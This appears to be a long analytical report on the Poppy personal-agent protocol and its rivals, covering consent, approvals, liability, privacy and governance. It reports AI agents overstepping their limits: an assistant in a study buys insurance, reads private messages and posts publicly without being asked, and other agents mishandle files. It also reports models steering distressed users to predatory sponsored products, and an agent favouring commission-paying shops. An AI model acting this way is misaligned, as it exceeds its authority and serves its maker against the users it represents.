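An agent can also serve the user badly because doing so benefits its maker. Suppose two shops sell the same parka. One charges $180 and pays Atlas's maker nothing, while the other charges $190 and pays a 5% commission. If Atlas recommends the more expensive shop, its maker earns $9.50 and the user pays $10 more. The user may approve the exact price without knowing about the cheaper shop. Poppy can't help with this choice, because Atlas makes it before fetching either shop's discovery document.

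*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026) points out that language models are expensive to run and that their use is growing faster than revenue. This makes advertising attractive, even to an industry that once described it as a "last resort".

*Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026) describes two experiments by Salvi and colleagues with 2,012 participants, in which the researchers picked sponsored e-books at random. People chose a sponsored book substantially more often when an AI promoted it in conversation than when it had a traditional placement in search results. The researchers also had people choose between keeping their book and taking $1, and found no significant sign that persuasion had left them with books they valued less. That is mildly reassuring, but the test is crude, because someone who would have paid $3 for the promoted book and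 $8 for another would keep either one.

The stakes are higher with loans than with e-books. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) tested whether twelve language models would promote a predatory sponsored product to a user in financial distress. Ten open models promoted it in 958 of 1,000 trials, and GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o promoted it in all 200 of their trials. Both OpenAI models are old, so newer ones may behave better.

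The same paper found that users could easily reduce ordinary sponsored recommendations by adding a short request for a neutral comparison table. With that request, the open models' rate of sponsored recommendations fell by a factor of 47, and the OpenAI models' rate fell to zero. This works for users who know to ask for the table and then read it, but people hand shopping to a personal agent so that they don't have to compare products themselves.

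Labels may not help much either. *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (2026) cites research by Allouah and colleagues in which AI shopping agents penalised products labelled "Sponsored" but favoured those the shopping platform endorsed. A shop could exploit this by replacing the label with its own endorsement. Even an accurate and balanced answer can steer a user, for example if the agent offers to complete the purchase at only one of the shops it compared.

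*ChatGPT Can't Sell (And That's Probably a Good Thing)* (2026) proposes that a general assistant stay on the buyer's side and that brands sell through separate, openly commercial agents. Poppy fits this well, since Atlas represents the user and Manzanita's agent plainly represents Manzanita. But the arrangement depends on Atlas's maker not taking money from Manzanita, or at least telling the user if it does.

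Technical rules alone are unlikely to secure that. *Towards an Agent-First Web* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about advertising. Publishers want agents to show their adverts, agent makers have little reason to show adverts that earn them nothing, and users would rather see none. The paper suggests sharing the revenue or requiring agents by law to carry the adverts. Either might satisfy publishers, but users would still see adverts they don't want. For a shopping agent, a duty to disclose commissions would be more useful.

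### Do people read what they approve?

Approval is supposed to catch many of these problems, so it matters how carefully people give it. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise an AI assistant through a simulated day of emails and travel. The assistant attempted 18 actions, 11 of which the day's tasks required. The other seven went beyond what the user had requested, such as buying $12 travel insurance, reading private messages and posting publicly that the user was away.

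One group approved or refused every action. For another, a language model let some actions through and asked about the rest, including all seven that nobody had requested. The last group set rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private data.

| Who decided | Unrequested actions stopped | Prompts per person | Total time per person |
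|---|---|---|---|
| The user, for every action | 60% | 18 | 142 seconds |
| A model, with the user deciding some | 54% | 10 | 120 seconds |
| The user's own rules, set in advance | 40% | 11 | 129 seconds |

The rules gave the weakest protection, mainly because people put off the decision. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, and when the assistant asked about an unrequested action, they usually agreed. Users had approved 133 of the 148 unrequested actions that went ahead in this group. The gap between this group and the one that decided every action was statistically significant, but the gap with the model's group was not after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons.

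Some of the approvals were probably sincere. In the group that decided everything, 30 of 34 people let the assistant call the airport to confirm the flight, which many travellers would welcome. It is harder to explain why 12 of the 34 let it read private messages.

That group spent about eight seconds on each decision, enough time to read a sentence but not to think hard about it. People may also be more careful with their own money and messages than they are in an 11-minute simulation.

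Yan's result is a warning for Poppy, which combines lasting permissions with approval of particular actions. Setting limits beforehand doesn't necessarily make people more careful when the agent makes a request, and may make them less careful if they assume their rules have already dealt with the dangerous ones. Participants in all three groups reported feeling in control.

Agents in everyday use have similar trouble. In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) tried five commercial agents from Anthropic and OpenAI in May and June 2026. Four of them relied at least partly on frequent requests for approval. The fifth, ChatGPT's agent mode, offered no way to set permissions for its remote browser. Michael and Roesner also cite earlier research that people grant too many permissions when prompts overwhelm them.

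*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases, the agent's actions were approved automatically, a setting some users turn on to avoid answering hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31 cases, the prompt showed a command without making clear what it would do to the files.

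The remedy is to ask less often and more clearly. Yan tested several ways to label 120 software tools by their consequences. Labels based on broad read, write and admin permissions matched the full human description for only 17% of the tools, while labels from a language model that read what each tool did matched for 73%. A user learns more from a named scope such as "Exchange or return items" than from "write", and more still from "Move to Saturday at 11:40 for $60". Standing permissions with firm limits could save the user's attention for unusual requests.

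### When an authorised action causes a loss

Suppose the user asks for a Saturday flight, and Atlas uses a standing permission to book a non-refundable Sunday flight for $400. Atlas made the mistake, and the airline responded to a valid request. Unless the airline or Atlas's maker agrees to a refund, the user loses the money.

Neely observed that Poppy's first announcement offered less on conflicts between an agent and its user than on access for companies. Permissions can weaken the user's position. If an agent signs in with a password and looks just like the user, the user can dispute who placed the order. With Poppy, the airline has a record that the user gave Atlas permission to book flights.

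The Ninth Circuit treated Comet's assistant as the user's tool, so a shop might argue that the user is also responsible for what the tool buys. But the court was interpreting a hacking law and didn't decide who pays for a mistaken purchase.

Companies can be liable for what their own agents tell customers. In 2024, a tribunal in British Columbia ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger whom its chatbot had misinformed about bereavement fares. The tribunal rejected the airline's argument that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions.

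A fair rule would put the loss on whoever could most easily have prevented it. If the airline described the fare wrongly, it should pay. If Atlas turned "Saturday" into "Sunday", its maker should pay. If the user saw "Sunday" on a clear screen and pressed the button, their claim is weaker, though Yan's results suggest this will happen quite often.

Any such rule needs evidence. The airline has a record of what it offered and sold, but the user's original request is in Atlas's logs, and Atlas's maker has an interest in the outcome. Signed approvals would prove what the user accepted but not what they asked for, so the user would also need a copy of the conversation.

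### What the company and the agent's maker learn

When a session continues after the user signs in, a business can link private questions they asked earlier to their name. Suppose the user, still signed out, has Atlas ask whether a jacket will fit in the seventh month of pregnancy. Ten minutes later, they sign in to return another jacket. Manzanita can now connect the pregnancy to a customer account, an address and a purchase history.

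Company-specific identifiers don't prevent this, because Manzanita sees the same one on every visit. Even if Atlas asked the question in a new session, Manzanita might be able to connect it to the account.

The agent's maker can link all of a user's identifiers, so it may know about both a prescription at a pharmacy and a missed payment at a bank. Neely warns that whoever sees sessions across many businesses can learn patterns of demand that no single business sees, and that knowing these patterns supports targeted advertising and charging different customers different prices.

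An agent can also infer things that the user never told it. Tech Times UK's *Meta's Muse AI Assistant Uncovers a User's Family Location* (2026) reports that, in early testing, Muse inferred where a user's family lived from an Amazon shipping address, and detailed interests from connected accounts. The address was stored for deliveries, but permission to read it didn't limit what Muse could infer from it.

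Narrower scopes reduce the problem by limiting the data an agent receives. Atlas's maker can't store an address that Manzanita never shared, or draw conclusions from it. AP2's *Privacy and Security* describes the same idea for payments, where specialised services handle card data and the shopping agent never receives it. But an agent usually has to know what it is buying, so its maker will still build up a list of purchases.

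The maker's own rules and privacy law determine what it may do with that list, and users have little way to compare makers. MLCommons, an industry group that develops tests for AI systems, has drafted a list of 25 privacy risks from agents but does not plan to have benchmarks based on it until 2027, according to *MLCommons catalogues 25 privacy risks posed by AI agents* (Rijo, 2026). An agent that ran entirely on the user's phone, unlike Muse, could keep its records there.

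## How it differs from other agent protocols

Technology companies, card networks and independent engineers have published at least nine other protocols for AI agents since late 2024. A shop that wants to admit Atlas may find it hard to tell from their names which ones it needs.

Agent protocols are easier to sort by the question each one answers. *Know Your Agent* (Loosemore, 2026), a briefing for public services and businesses, suggests two questions: who sent this request, and what did the person allow? A purchase adds two more: how do requests travel between the agent and the shop, and how does the agent order and pay? Poppy mainly covers what the user has allowed, but it overlaps with protocols for the other three questions.

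### Which agent is this?

Cloudflare, a company that protects websites from unwanted traffic, published Web Bot Auth in May 2025. *Explaining Web Bot Auth* (Rijo, 2026) describes how the agent's maker publishes a public key on its own domain and the agent signs every request it sends. Three extra lines in the request contain the signature, a list of what it covers and the address where the website can find the key.

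The signature has to cover the domain the agent is contacting and include an expiry time, but it doesn't have to cover the particular page or the content of the request. The specification recommends that signatures expire within 24 hours. Cloudflare suggests about a minute, because it doesn't check whether someone has already used a signature.

If a thief copies an Atlas signature that covers only Manzanita's domain, they can use it to pass as Atlas when requesting any page on the site until it expires. That matters little if the page is a size chart, but it is serious if the request is for a refund. Poppy's DPoP proofs are stricter because each one covers a single URL and is tied to a particular token.

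Web Bot Auth has an advantage earlier in the visit because most websites that use it check signatures at a proxy, a server that filters traffic before it reaches the website. Under Poppy, Atlas sends its signed statement to the shop's own session server, and an overly strict filter might reject the request on the way. A Web Bot Auth signature could get Atlas past the filter, which would help prevent accidental blocks like those at Walmart.

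OpenAI's ChatGPT agent already signs its requests. Google signs only some of its agent's requests, calls the signing experimental and tells websites to keep checking network addresses as well. On 1 September 2026, a working group of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets internet standards, adopted the specification for these signatures. By then, Cloudflare had been using them in its verified bots programme for 14 months.

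An agent that supports both Poppy and Web Bot Auth has to identify itself twice. It may be able to use the same published keys for both, because Poppy agents publish OAuth metadata and Web Bot Auth now accepts an OAuth metadata file as a place to find keys.

On 14 October 2025, Visa and Cloudflare launched the Trusted Agent Protocol, which uses the same kind of signature. According to Visa's announcement, an agent can also send the shop its purpose (browsing or buying), data that helps the shop recognise a returning customer, and payment details. Visa keeps a directory of registered agents, which shops can use to check an agent that contacts them.

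Poppy's signatures don't show whether an agent's maker is honest, so a listing in Visa's directory gives a shop some reassurance. A small agent maker might also register once with Visa instead of having to persuade thousands of shops that have never heard of it. But the directory gives Visa power over which agents shops will trust. Neely advises businesses to ask whether an uncertified agent, or one that uses a different payment system, could still reach them.

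Dina calls Visa's protocol a rival to Poppy and reports that Visa connected to ChatGPT in June so that agents could buy from about 175 million merchants. This gives Visa a large lead in payments, but many of Poppy's intended tasks don't involve a payment.

If Atlas buys boots through guest checkout, Visa's protocol can identify Atlas and help with the card payment. The shop doesn't need to know what Atlas may do in the customer's account, because the purchase doesn't use one. To cancel a hotel booking, however, Atlas has to show the hotel whose booking it is and that this person has allowed Atlas to cancel it. Birch (2026), in *Trust Me, I'm an Agent*, a talk written for merchants, argues that Visa's and Mastercard's schemes show that an agent is registered with a card network, but don't provide portable, legally recognised proof of whom the agent represents or what that person has authorised.

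Poppy provides some of what Birch says is missing, since the hotel can see which guest signed in and which scopes they granted. But it doesn't provide the portable proof he wants, because a guest's permission at one hotel doesn't work at another.

The two protocols overlap most when a customer buys from their own account. Both identify Atlas and tell the shop something about the customer, and that information could conflict. For example, Visa's recognition data might match an old account with the customer's work email, while the customer signs in through Poppy to a newer one. Manzanita should use the account the customer signed in to, since the recognition data came from the agent.

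"Rival" fairly describes the part that identifies agents, but is misleading about the rest. poppy.md, the independent tracker, wrote in October that a business might end up checking both. Visa was a Poppy partner by the release of version 1.0.

### What has the user allowed?

PACT, the Personal Agent Consent & Trust Protocol, is the closest to Poppy and addresses the same problem. Decagon and Instinct announced it on 6 October 2026, the same day Sierra and Meta announced Poppy. Decagon makes customer-service agents for companies, as Sierra does, and Instinct has a personal agent, as Meta does. Instinct was also one of Poppy's first partners.

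According to poppy.md, PACT covers the agent's identity and the customer's authority when one agent deals with another. Poppy covers those too, along with web pages and APIs. Manzanita could have used PACT when Atlas talked with its company agent about the jacket, but it would have needed something else for the size chart.

Shops could support both, but this would be worse for users than supporting two card networks. Suppose a user lets Atlas change orders under PACT, and later lets it see orders under Poppy. The user then removes Atlas from the shop's list of Poppy agents, believing this withdraws all its access. Unless the shop has linked the two systems, Atlas can still change orders through the company agent, because the shop still has a valid record of that permission.

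The makers of PACT also had a commercial reason to cooperate. A company that uses a Decagon agent wants customers to reach it through Muse. According to *Personal Agent Protocol 1.0 공개*, Muse now looks for a Poppy file on every site it visits. Decagon would struggle to sell a system for admitting personal agents if it didn't work with Meta's.

By 11 October, five days after both announcements, poppy.md described PACT as an input to Poppy's working group rather than a rival, "at least on paper". It is unclear whether the working group combined the two designs or read the PACT document and changed nothing. *Personal Agent Protocol 1.0 공개* lists the main changes in version 1.0 and credits Shopify with helping to write the commerce extension, but doesn't mention PACT. PACT has probably ended as a separate standard, though that is a guess based on how quickly its makers moved towards Poppy and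 how widely Poppy has spread since.

AAuth, by D. Hardt of Hellō, is a more ambitious attempt to solve the same problem. The IETF hasn't assigned it to a working group. Draft 09, from July 2026, expires on 5 January 2027 unless Hardt replaces it.

AAuth has four levels. In the simplest, the agent signs a request and the company decides what to allow based on which agent it is. In the next, the company itself asks the user for permission, much as in Poppy's direct sign-in. The third adds a person server, which the user chooses to represent them. It tells the company who the user is and confirms that they consented to the access. In the fourth, the company also has a separate server that decides on access, and the two servers communicate with each other.

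The person server can also supervise a whole task, called a mission. For example, Atlas might propose to book a weekend in Lisbon for under $900. The user can ask questions before approving. After that, each time Atlas needs access to an airline or a hotel, the server compares the request with the mission and keeps a record. If Atlas asks to see the user's pharmacy orders, the server can refuse, because booking the trip doesn't normally require them.

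Poppy has nothing like this, and a mission could prevent some misuse that no single company would notice. But the person server would have to judge requests against a plain-language description, and AAuth allows an AI to do this. The server would also see which companies the user deals with and why, so the user would need to trust whoever runs it at least as much as they trust the agent's maker.

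AAuth also lets companies send events to an agent, such as news of a delayed flight, a feature still on Poppy's roadmap. These advantages matter little until companies support AAuth. They can adopt it one level at a time, which should help, but Poppy already has Muse and Shopify's merchants.

Searching for these protocols by abbreviation may turn up the wrong ones. Charles calls the Personal Agent Protocol "PAP", but *Principal Agent Protocol (PAP)* (Baur, 2026) uses the same letters for a different protocol, which covers transactions between agents under human control. Two other proposals share the abbreviation PACT with Decagon's protocol. *PACT* (Valverde, 2026) proposes the Private Agent Consent and Trust Profile, a set of privacy rules for OAuth with almost the same full name as Decagon's protocol. *PACT* (Sharma, 2026) uses the letters for "Propose, Agree, Complete, Trust", a system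 of contracts that ties an agent's payment to proof that it has done the work.

All three are Internet-Drafts, the IETF's format for work in progress. Individuals can submit them, so a draft on its website doesn't necessarily have the IETF's support.

### How do the requests travel?

MCP, which Anthropic released in November 2024, presents a shop's functions to an agent as tools. poppy.md describes MCP as one way for an agent to connect to a shop, while Poppy determines whether the agent is allowed in and how much access it gets.

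This is mostly right, but MCP has its own sign-in rules based on OAuth. A shop could let customers connect Atlas to its MCP server and give Atlas limited access without using Poppy at all. If the server is the only interface the shop offers to agents, Poppy adds relatively little. It mainly provides a standard place to find the server and a session that can start before the customer signs in. Poppy is more useful if the shop also has a website and a company agent, because the customer's permissions then apply to all three.

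Google announced the Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) in April 2025, and the Linux Foundation now hosts it. In A2A, an agent publishes a "card" that lists its skills and address. Another agent sends it a message, which can start a task with a status such as working, waiting for input or completed. Tasks suit long jobs. For example, if Atlas asks a hotel's agent for twelve rooms, it may have to wait until the next day for a price.

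A2A overlaps with Poppy's conversations, since a company agent could use either to talk with Atlas. Poppy's version is designed for customer service, so it distinguishes people from AI agents, lets the user take over, and keeps the customer's sign-in within the same session. A2A is more general, so it also suits two agents working for the same business with no customer involved.

Poppy may be able to accommodate A2A. In the draft 0.1 example on the Personal Agent Protocol website, the company agent's entry has a list of protocols. The only one listed has the type "poppy", but the list could include others.

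### How does the agent buy and pay?

Poppy's commerce extension connects to the Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP), a shopping format that Google, Shopify and several retailers launched on 11 January 2026. The two work together once Atlas starts to shop, but UCP also has its own way to find a shop's functions and its own OAuth sign-in for linking a customer's account. A shop that uses both therefore has to maintain two descriptions of itself and decide which sign-in to offer.

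OpenAI and Stripe released the Agentic Commerce Protocol (ACP) on 29 September 2025, along with a feature for buying things inside ChatGPT. A shop that uses ACP accepts requests to create, change and complete a checkout, and ChatGPT shows the result to the customer. When the customer confirms, Stripe can issue a payment token that works only for that shop and up to a set amount. The shop gets paid without ChatGPT giving it the card number.

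ACP and UCP compete to handle checkout. An agent that supports only ACP can't check out at a shop that supports only UCP. ACP currently overlaps less with Poppy than with UCP because Poppy has no payment extension yet. Stripe backs both ACP and Poppy, so it will have some influence over whether Poppy's payment extension reuses ACP or replaces part of it.

Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol, AP2, in September 2025. Its purpose is to prove that the customer agreed to a purchase, whichever company handles the payment. Its designers intended it as an addition to A2A, MCP and UCP. If the customer is present, a purchase goes roughly like this:

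1. Atlas and the shop put together a cart, and the shop signs it to promise that it will supply those goods on those terms.
2. Atlas shows the cart on a trusted screen, one that the payment system relies on to get the customer's informed consent.
3. The customer approves, for instance with a fingerprint, and this creates a signed record called a checkout mandate. The shop keeps it as evidence in case of a dispute.
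4. The bank and the card network can receive a separate payment mandate, which they use to decide whether to release the money.

AP2 also works when the customer is away. Suppose a customer wants to buy a $120 pair of boots if the price falls below $100. Atlas repeats the instruction, and the customer signs an open mandate with that condition. When the price drops to $95, Atlas can close the mandate and buy the boots. If the instruction was only "some warm boots", the shop may be unsure which boots qualify and can require the customer to come back and confirm.

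AP2 is close to the signed approvals and payments on Poppy's roadmap, but it covers only purchases. A traveller who cancels a cheap ticket may lose the whole fare without making a new payment, so there may be nothing to sign under AP2. If Poppy adds signed approvals, they would be most valuable for actions like this.

### One purchase, step by step

Suppose the user wants a pair of boots from Manzanita for at most $150. The boots cost $140, and the user has $20 of store credit there, which they have to sign in to use.

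| Step | Protocols that can handle it | Overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Atlas gets past the shop's bot filter | Web Bot Auth, Visa's protocol | Little, since Visa's uses the same kind of signature |
| Atlas finds out what the shop offers | Poppy, UCP, A2A | Each has its own file |
| Atlas opens a session | Poppy | Atlas identifies itself a second time |
| The user signs in to use the credit | Poppy, UCP, MCP | All three use OAuth, but each can have its own sign-in |
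| Atlas asks whether the boots run small | Poppy, A2A | Both carry conversations between agents |
| Atlas checks the stock in size 9 | MCP, OpenAPI, UCP | The shop chooses which to offer |
| Atlas fills the cart and applies the credit | UCP, ACP | Direct competition |
| The user approves a price of $120 | AP2, the Operations extension that Charles describes | Two records of one decision |
| Atlas pays | AP2, ACP, Visa's protocol | Different parts of the payment, with Poppy perhaps to follow |

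Most of the overlaps make more work for programmers but don't affect the user. Manzanita can generate its discovery files from one database, and Atlas can sign its requests in two ways in a fraction of a second.

The user may have to sign in and give approval twice. If the Operations extension and AP2 each ask the user to approve the same $120, the second request adds no information and is one more prompt to click through. Manzanita and Atlas would do better to show the terms once and save the user's answer in both records.

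Suppose the store credit expires after the user has approved $120 but before Atlas pays. The price rises to $140, which is still under the user's $150 limit, but neither approval covers the new amount, so Atlas should ask again. If the change reaches only one of the systems, the shop could have an approved order for $140 and a payment mandate for $120. The payment should then fail, which is annoying but much better than charging the user an extra $20 without asking.

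### Layers or rivals?

poppy.md presents the protocols as layers for identity, consent, transport and commerce, though it calls this its own reading and expects some of them to "merge or fade". The purchase of the boots supports the idea of layers up to a point. Atlas needs to identify itself, get permission, send requests and pay, and no protocol in the table does all of this well. Poppy also reuses MCP, OpenAPI and UCP, which would be an odd thing to do with rivals.

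But the layers don't stay separate, because each protocol's makers have reasons to add the next step. UCP includes sign-in because that makes a shopping protocol more useful. Poppy's makers plan a payment extension, since permission to buy is more useful if the agent can also pay. Neely argues that the money is in permissions and payments, which would give makers another reason to expand. AP2's overview warns that separate payment systems would be expensive for merchants and limit where a customer's agent could shop, and small shops would find it hardest to maintain several.

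The pressure to merge is probably strongest for consent, because a user with two sets of permissions at the same shop can easily withdraw one and forget the other. This is a good reason for PACT's makers to work with Poppy, and it would apply equally to AAuth if that became popular.

Web Bot Auth may become the common way to identify agents. According to Rijo, both Visa's protocol and Mastercard's Agent Pay build on it, so the card networks can compete over which agents they approve while using the same method to recognise them. Poppy's own signed statements would still be useful for opening a session, even if a website had already checked the agent's signature.

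A single protocol is less likely to dominate payments. Shops already accept Visa, Mastercard and PayPal, and payment companies hide most of the differences from them. These companies could do the same for AP2 and ACP, provided that customers don't have to approve the same purchase twice.

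## Who controls the standard and who uses it

Once a shop has built its systems around Poppy, it depends on whoever writes the next version. Sierra and Meta call Poppy an open standard, which can mean that anyone may read the rules, build software that follows them, or help change them. In the strictest sense, "open" means that the founders can't change the rules on their own.

Anyone may read Poppy and build on it. Other companies have helped change it, though it's unclear how a newcomer can take part. Sierra and Meta can probably still change it on their own.

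### What the licence allows

The specification and the record of its changes are on a public website. Sierra and Meta released the first draft under the Apache License 2.0, which lets anyone use it for free. Anyone who passes on a copy has to include the licence and mark what they changed.

The founders can't take this permission back. If they released version 2.0 on stricter terms, Manzanita could keep using version 1.0, assuming version 1.0 carries the same licence as the draft.

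Permission to copy a text isn't always enough, because a company can hold a patent on a method that the text describes. Under the Apache licence, everyone who contributes to a work lets others use the patents that their contribution would otherwise infringe. A company that sues over patents in the work loses that protection. But the licence is designed for software, and it is less certain how far it protects a programmer who writes a new program from a specification. It also doesn't bind a patent owner who contributed nothing. These gaps are more likely to concern a bank's lawyers than a small shop.

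The licence doesn't cover trademarks either. Anyone who dislikes a rule in Poppy can publish an altered version, but may have to rename it.

An agent's maker can therefore support Poppy without a contract with Sierra or Meta, but shops and other companies each decide which agents to admit.

### Software from outside

Datalayer, Charles's company, quickly used this freedom to build software kits in Python and TypeScript for both personal agents and companies. The kits follow draft 0.1 of the protocol, but have Datalayer's own version number, 0.11.

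According to Charles, Datalayer also listed every MUST and SHOULD in the draft. In technical standards, MUST marks a requirement, and SHOULD marks a strong recommendation that a developer may ignore for a good reason. Datalayer's 91 test cases pair its own software with itself, so having Muse visit a company that uses one of the kits would be a harder test.

The kits would give Manzanita's programmers ready-made code for discovery, sessions and sign-in, but they would still have to connect the shop's customer accounts and its company agent, and write the code that exchanges a jacket. An agent's maker has to add a safe place to store tokens and a way to sign messages with its private key.

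The independent security review led to a fix that matters for mediated sign-in. If Atlas's service sends a user's password to a shop and the shop's server redirects the request to another address, a careless program resends the whole request there, including the password. Datalayer's kits don't resend the contents.

Datalayer also publishes a list of unresolved security points. Before using the kits with real customers, a company should read that list and check which version of the protocol the kits support. Software that supports only draft 0.1 may not find the permissions in a version 1.0 file.

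### Who decides on changes

Outsiders have already influenced the protocol by testing drafts, and one of them, Shopify, helped write the commerce extension. Decagon, one of the makers of PACT, belongs to a working group, according to poppy.md.

Companies can write their own extensions, but changing the core is different. On the Personal Agent Protocol website, the founders write that "any company can take part", but in context they are inviting companies that offer a website, an API or an agent to use the protocol. In October, the site's home page did not explain how a company joins the working group, who decides on a proposal, or what happens when the partners disagree.

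Other agent protocols have gone further toward independent control. Google handed A2A to the Linux Foundation. Web Bot Auth went to the IETF, where anyone can join a working group's mailing list and object to a proposal. Cloudflare published the first version of that specification but can't change it on its own.

Sierra and Meta can reasonably defend their control of the standard on grounds of speed. Poppy reached version 1.0 in less than six weeks, whereas Web Bot Auth had been public for 16 months before an IETF working group adopted it. A committee of a hundred companies would probably not have agreed on Poppy's first draft yet. The defence gets weaker as more shops depend on the protocol, because a sudden change then does more damage.

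If version 2.0 required every personal agent to appear in a directory run by Meta, Meta could keep a rival agent out of every shop that had moved to that version. Anyone could still read the standard and write software that followed it, so it would be as open as before in those two senses.

The rival could keep using version 1.0 or publish its own version without the directory. Neither would help much if Muse and Shopify moved to the version with the directory, since most shops would follow them. But Sierra and Meta would have to persuade Shopify first, and Shopify has no obvious interest in letting Meta choose which agents may buy from its merchants. For now, the need to keep partners like Shopify probably restrains Sierra and Meta more than any written rule does.

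Neely advises executives to ask who governs the standard, whether it is "open to challenge", and whether anyone can change the default terms without notice. A company planning to spend a significant amount on Poppy should ask the founders these questions and get the answers in writing.

### From ten organisations to more than a hundred

On the day of the announcement, 6 October, poppy.md counted ten organisations, including the two founders. The others were Shopify, Stripe, Walmart, the home loan company Rocket, the agent maker Instinct, Decagon, and two makers of call-centre software, Genesys and NiCE. Sierra and Meta didn't publish quite the same list. Thirty-five more companies joined as design partners on 9 October, including OpenAI, Visa, Mastercard, Cloudflare, Notion and Zendesk. Another 60 joined with version 1.0, which took the total above 100, according to *Personal Agent Protocol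 1.0 공개*.

A design partner usually tries out an early version and comments on it, without promising to launch anything. It can also back several protocols at once. Stripe, Shopify, Microsoft and the payments company Worldpay had already joined Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol, according to Dina. Joining is an easy way for a large company to avoid being left out.

The most significant names are those of Sierra's competitors Decagon, Genesys, NiCE and Zendesk, which also sell customer-service software. They would be among the first to suffer if the protocol worked better with Sierra's agents than with theirs, so they are well placed to notice any such bias and have good reason to complain about it. Their presence doesn't prove that the protocol is fair to them, though, because they may have felt they had no choice once Muse used it.

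OpenAI's place on the list calls for a little more caution, because Taylor, who runs Sierra with Bavor, also chairs OpenAI's board, which may have made it easier to bring OpenAI in. The connection doesn't show much more than that, since a board's chair doesn't normally choose which protocols a company's products support, and OpenAI has its own shopping protocol with Stripe. Being on the list also doesn't mean that ChatGPT looks for Poppy files.

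Anthropic, Google and Amazon were missing from the October lists. It is unclear whether any of them was among the 60 companies that joined in November.

Amazon's absence is the easiest to understand, because the company was blocking Muse at the time. Google has its own protocols for shopping and payments. But its parent, Alphabet, has a financial interest in Poppy's success because its venture capital arm, GV, is an investor in Sierra, according to Sierra's *Series F (Building the digital front door)* (2026). Anthropic created MCP, which companies can already use as an interface under Poppy.

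Anthropic, Google and Amazon can use the protocol without joining anything. Anthropic could make Claude look for poppy.json at any time, and Google could do the same with Gemini. Unless they do, people who use those agents gain nothing when a shop publishes the file. If Amazon doesn't adopt the protocol, nobody can use Poppy there, whichever agent they have.

### What people can use now

Far fewer companies have something working than have a logo on the list. *Personal Agent Protocol 1.0 공개* describes five in mid-November:

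| Company | What it had in place | What was missing or uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Shopify | Publishes a Poppy file for every shop automatically | The three shops in a check on 17 November used draft 0.4 |
| Meta | Muse looks for a Poppy file first on every site, for all users | How often it finds one it can use |
| Mercury | Balances, recent transactions, expenses, budgets, receipts and requests to send money | Its file also used draft 0.4 |
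| Turkish Airlines | Fares, flight status, stopovers, existing bookings and upgrades | Completing a purchase within the conversation |
| Synchrony | No working function announced | Still exploring how agents could help customers find products |

Sierra listed Synchrony, an American consumer finance company, alongside Mercury and Turkish Airlines among the companies using Poppy. But according to the text of Sierra's announcement, Synchrony is still only exploring how a personal agent might find products that suit both a customer's budget and Synchrony's financing.

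Rocket also had a plan but no product when it became a partner. Dina reports that Rocket said Muse would move across Rocket's platform, from finding a home to arranging the loan. Rocket said this before the founders had published a draft of the standard.

Mercury is the most interesting of the five, because banks have more reason than most companies to keep agents out. It lets agents request transfers but keeps its own approval rules, which is close to the middle ground that Poppy's founders promised. Turkish Airlines has been more cautious and offers agents mostly information.

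A company can buy Sierra's product without adopting its protocol. Sierra counts JPMorganChase among its customers, but the bank confirmed in the autumn that it keeps personal agents out of customer accounts.

The number of shops is large, but it measures only how many files exist. A better measure would be how many returns, bookings or transfers agents complete through Poppy, and how many fail. Sierra's main figures for version 1.0 were about partners.

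### Files in the wrong version

*Personal Agent Protocol 1.0 공개* reports that three Shopify shops and Mercury were still publishing files in draft 0.4 shortly after version 1.0 came out. An agent built only for version 1.0 can't use those files.

Shopify generates the files automatically, so even three shops with the same outdated version suggest that most or all of its merchants had it. Mercury's file needs a separate explanation because the bank isn't a Shopify shop. Perhaps Shopify and Mercury had both built their systems on the last draft and were waiting to switch.

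A delay of three or four days is common in software, but this one matters more because Sierra had announced the specification and its support in Muse and at Shopify together. Either Muse could still read draft 0.4, or the protocol's biggest personal agent couldn't use the files of its biggest group of shops. The first seems much more likely, since Meta had tested the drafts for weeks. A small developer who read the announcement and built an agent for version 1.0 would have been unable to use those files.

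Every agent looks for the file at the same address, which makes switching versions awkward. If a shop replaces its 0.4 file with a 1.0 file, agents that support only the draft can no longer read it, but if the shop waits, it loses the newer agents. The simplest solution is for agents to support both versions for a few months, using the version number in each file to pick the right set of rules.

It is unclear whether Shopify and Mercury have corrected their files since then. Shopify could correct the files for all its merchants with one change to its software. Before relying on version 1.0, a developer should check by opening any Shopify shop's file, which takes a few seconds.

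The protocol may also have changed too fast for its users. It went through four drafts in a month, according to Lane's *Poppy Arrived Through The Platforms* (API Evangelist, 2026). A company that kept its system up to date with each draft would have had to revise it about once a week.

### Why platforms came first

A new standard of this kind usually has trouble getting started. It works only if shops publish a file and agents look for it, and neither has a reason to start before the other does.

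Poppy got around this because two companies, Meta and Shopify, could act for many others. Lane describes this pattern in the article's title, and the table above shows that only a handful of companies had built something of their own, while a vast number of shops got their file from a platform.

Many merchants with a Poppy file therefore never chose to have one, and some may not know what it does. Their participation mostly reflects Shopify's opinion of the protocol rather than their own.

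Sierra could promote the protocol in a similar way. It builds agents for hundreds of companies and could presumably offer to connect them all to Poppy. Banks and insurers would be slower to connect than shops, because each must decide what an agent may do with a customer's money or medical claims.

Adoption through platforms also shifts some power over the standard from its founders to the platforms. Each company can define its own permissions, but a shop with two employees will probably keep whatever Shopify provides. If Shopify combined seeing orders and seeing addresses into one permission, shoppers at many shops would have to grant both, even though the protocol lets a shop separate them.

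### Who makes money from a free standard

Neely argues that people rarely pay to use an open standard itself, but that it can be "free to adopt and still be expensive to rely on". He says the money goes to whoever controls certain points around the standard: discovery, the default permissions, the view of sessions, and liability for an agent's mistakes.

The usual reply is that anyone can implement Poppy. If Meta charged shops too much to reach Muse's users, the shops could use the same file to accept other agents. If Sierra charged too much for a company agent, Decagon or Genesys could supply one that uses the same protocol. This reply answers some of Neely's points better than others.

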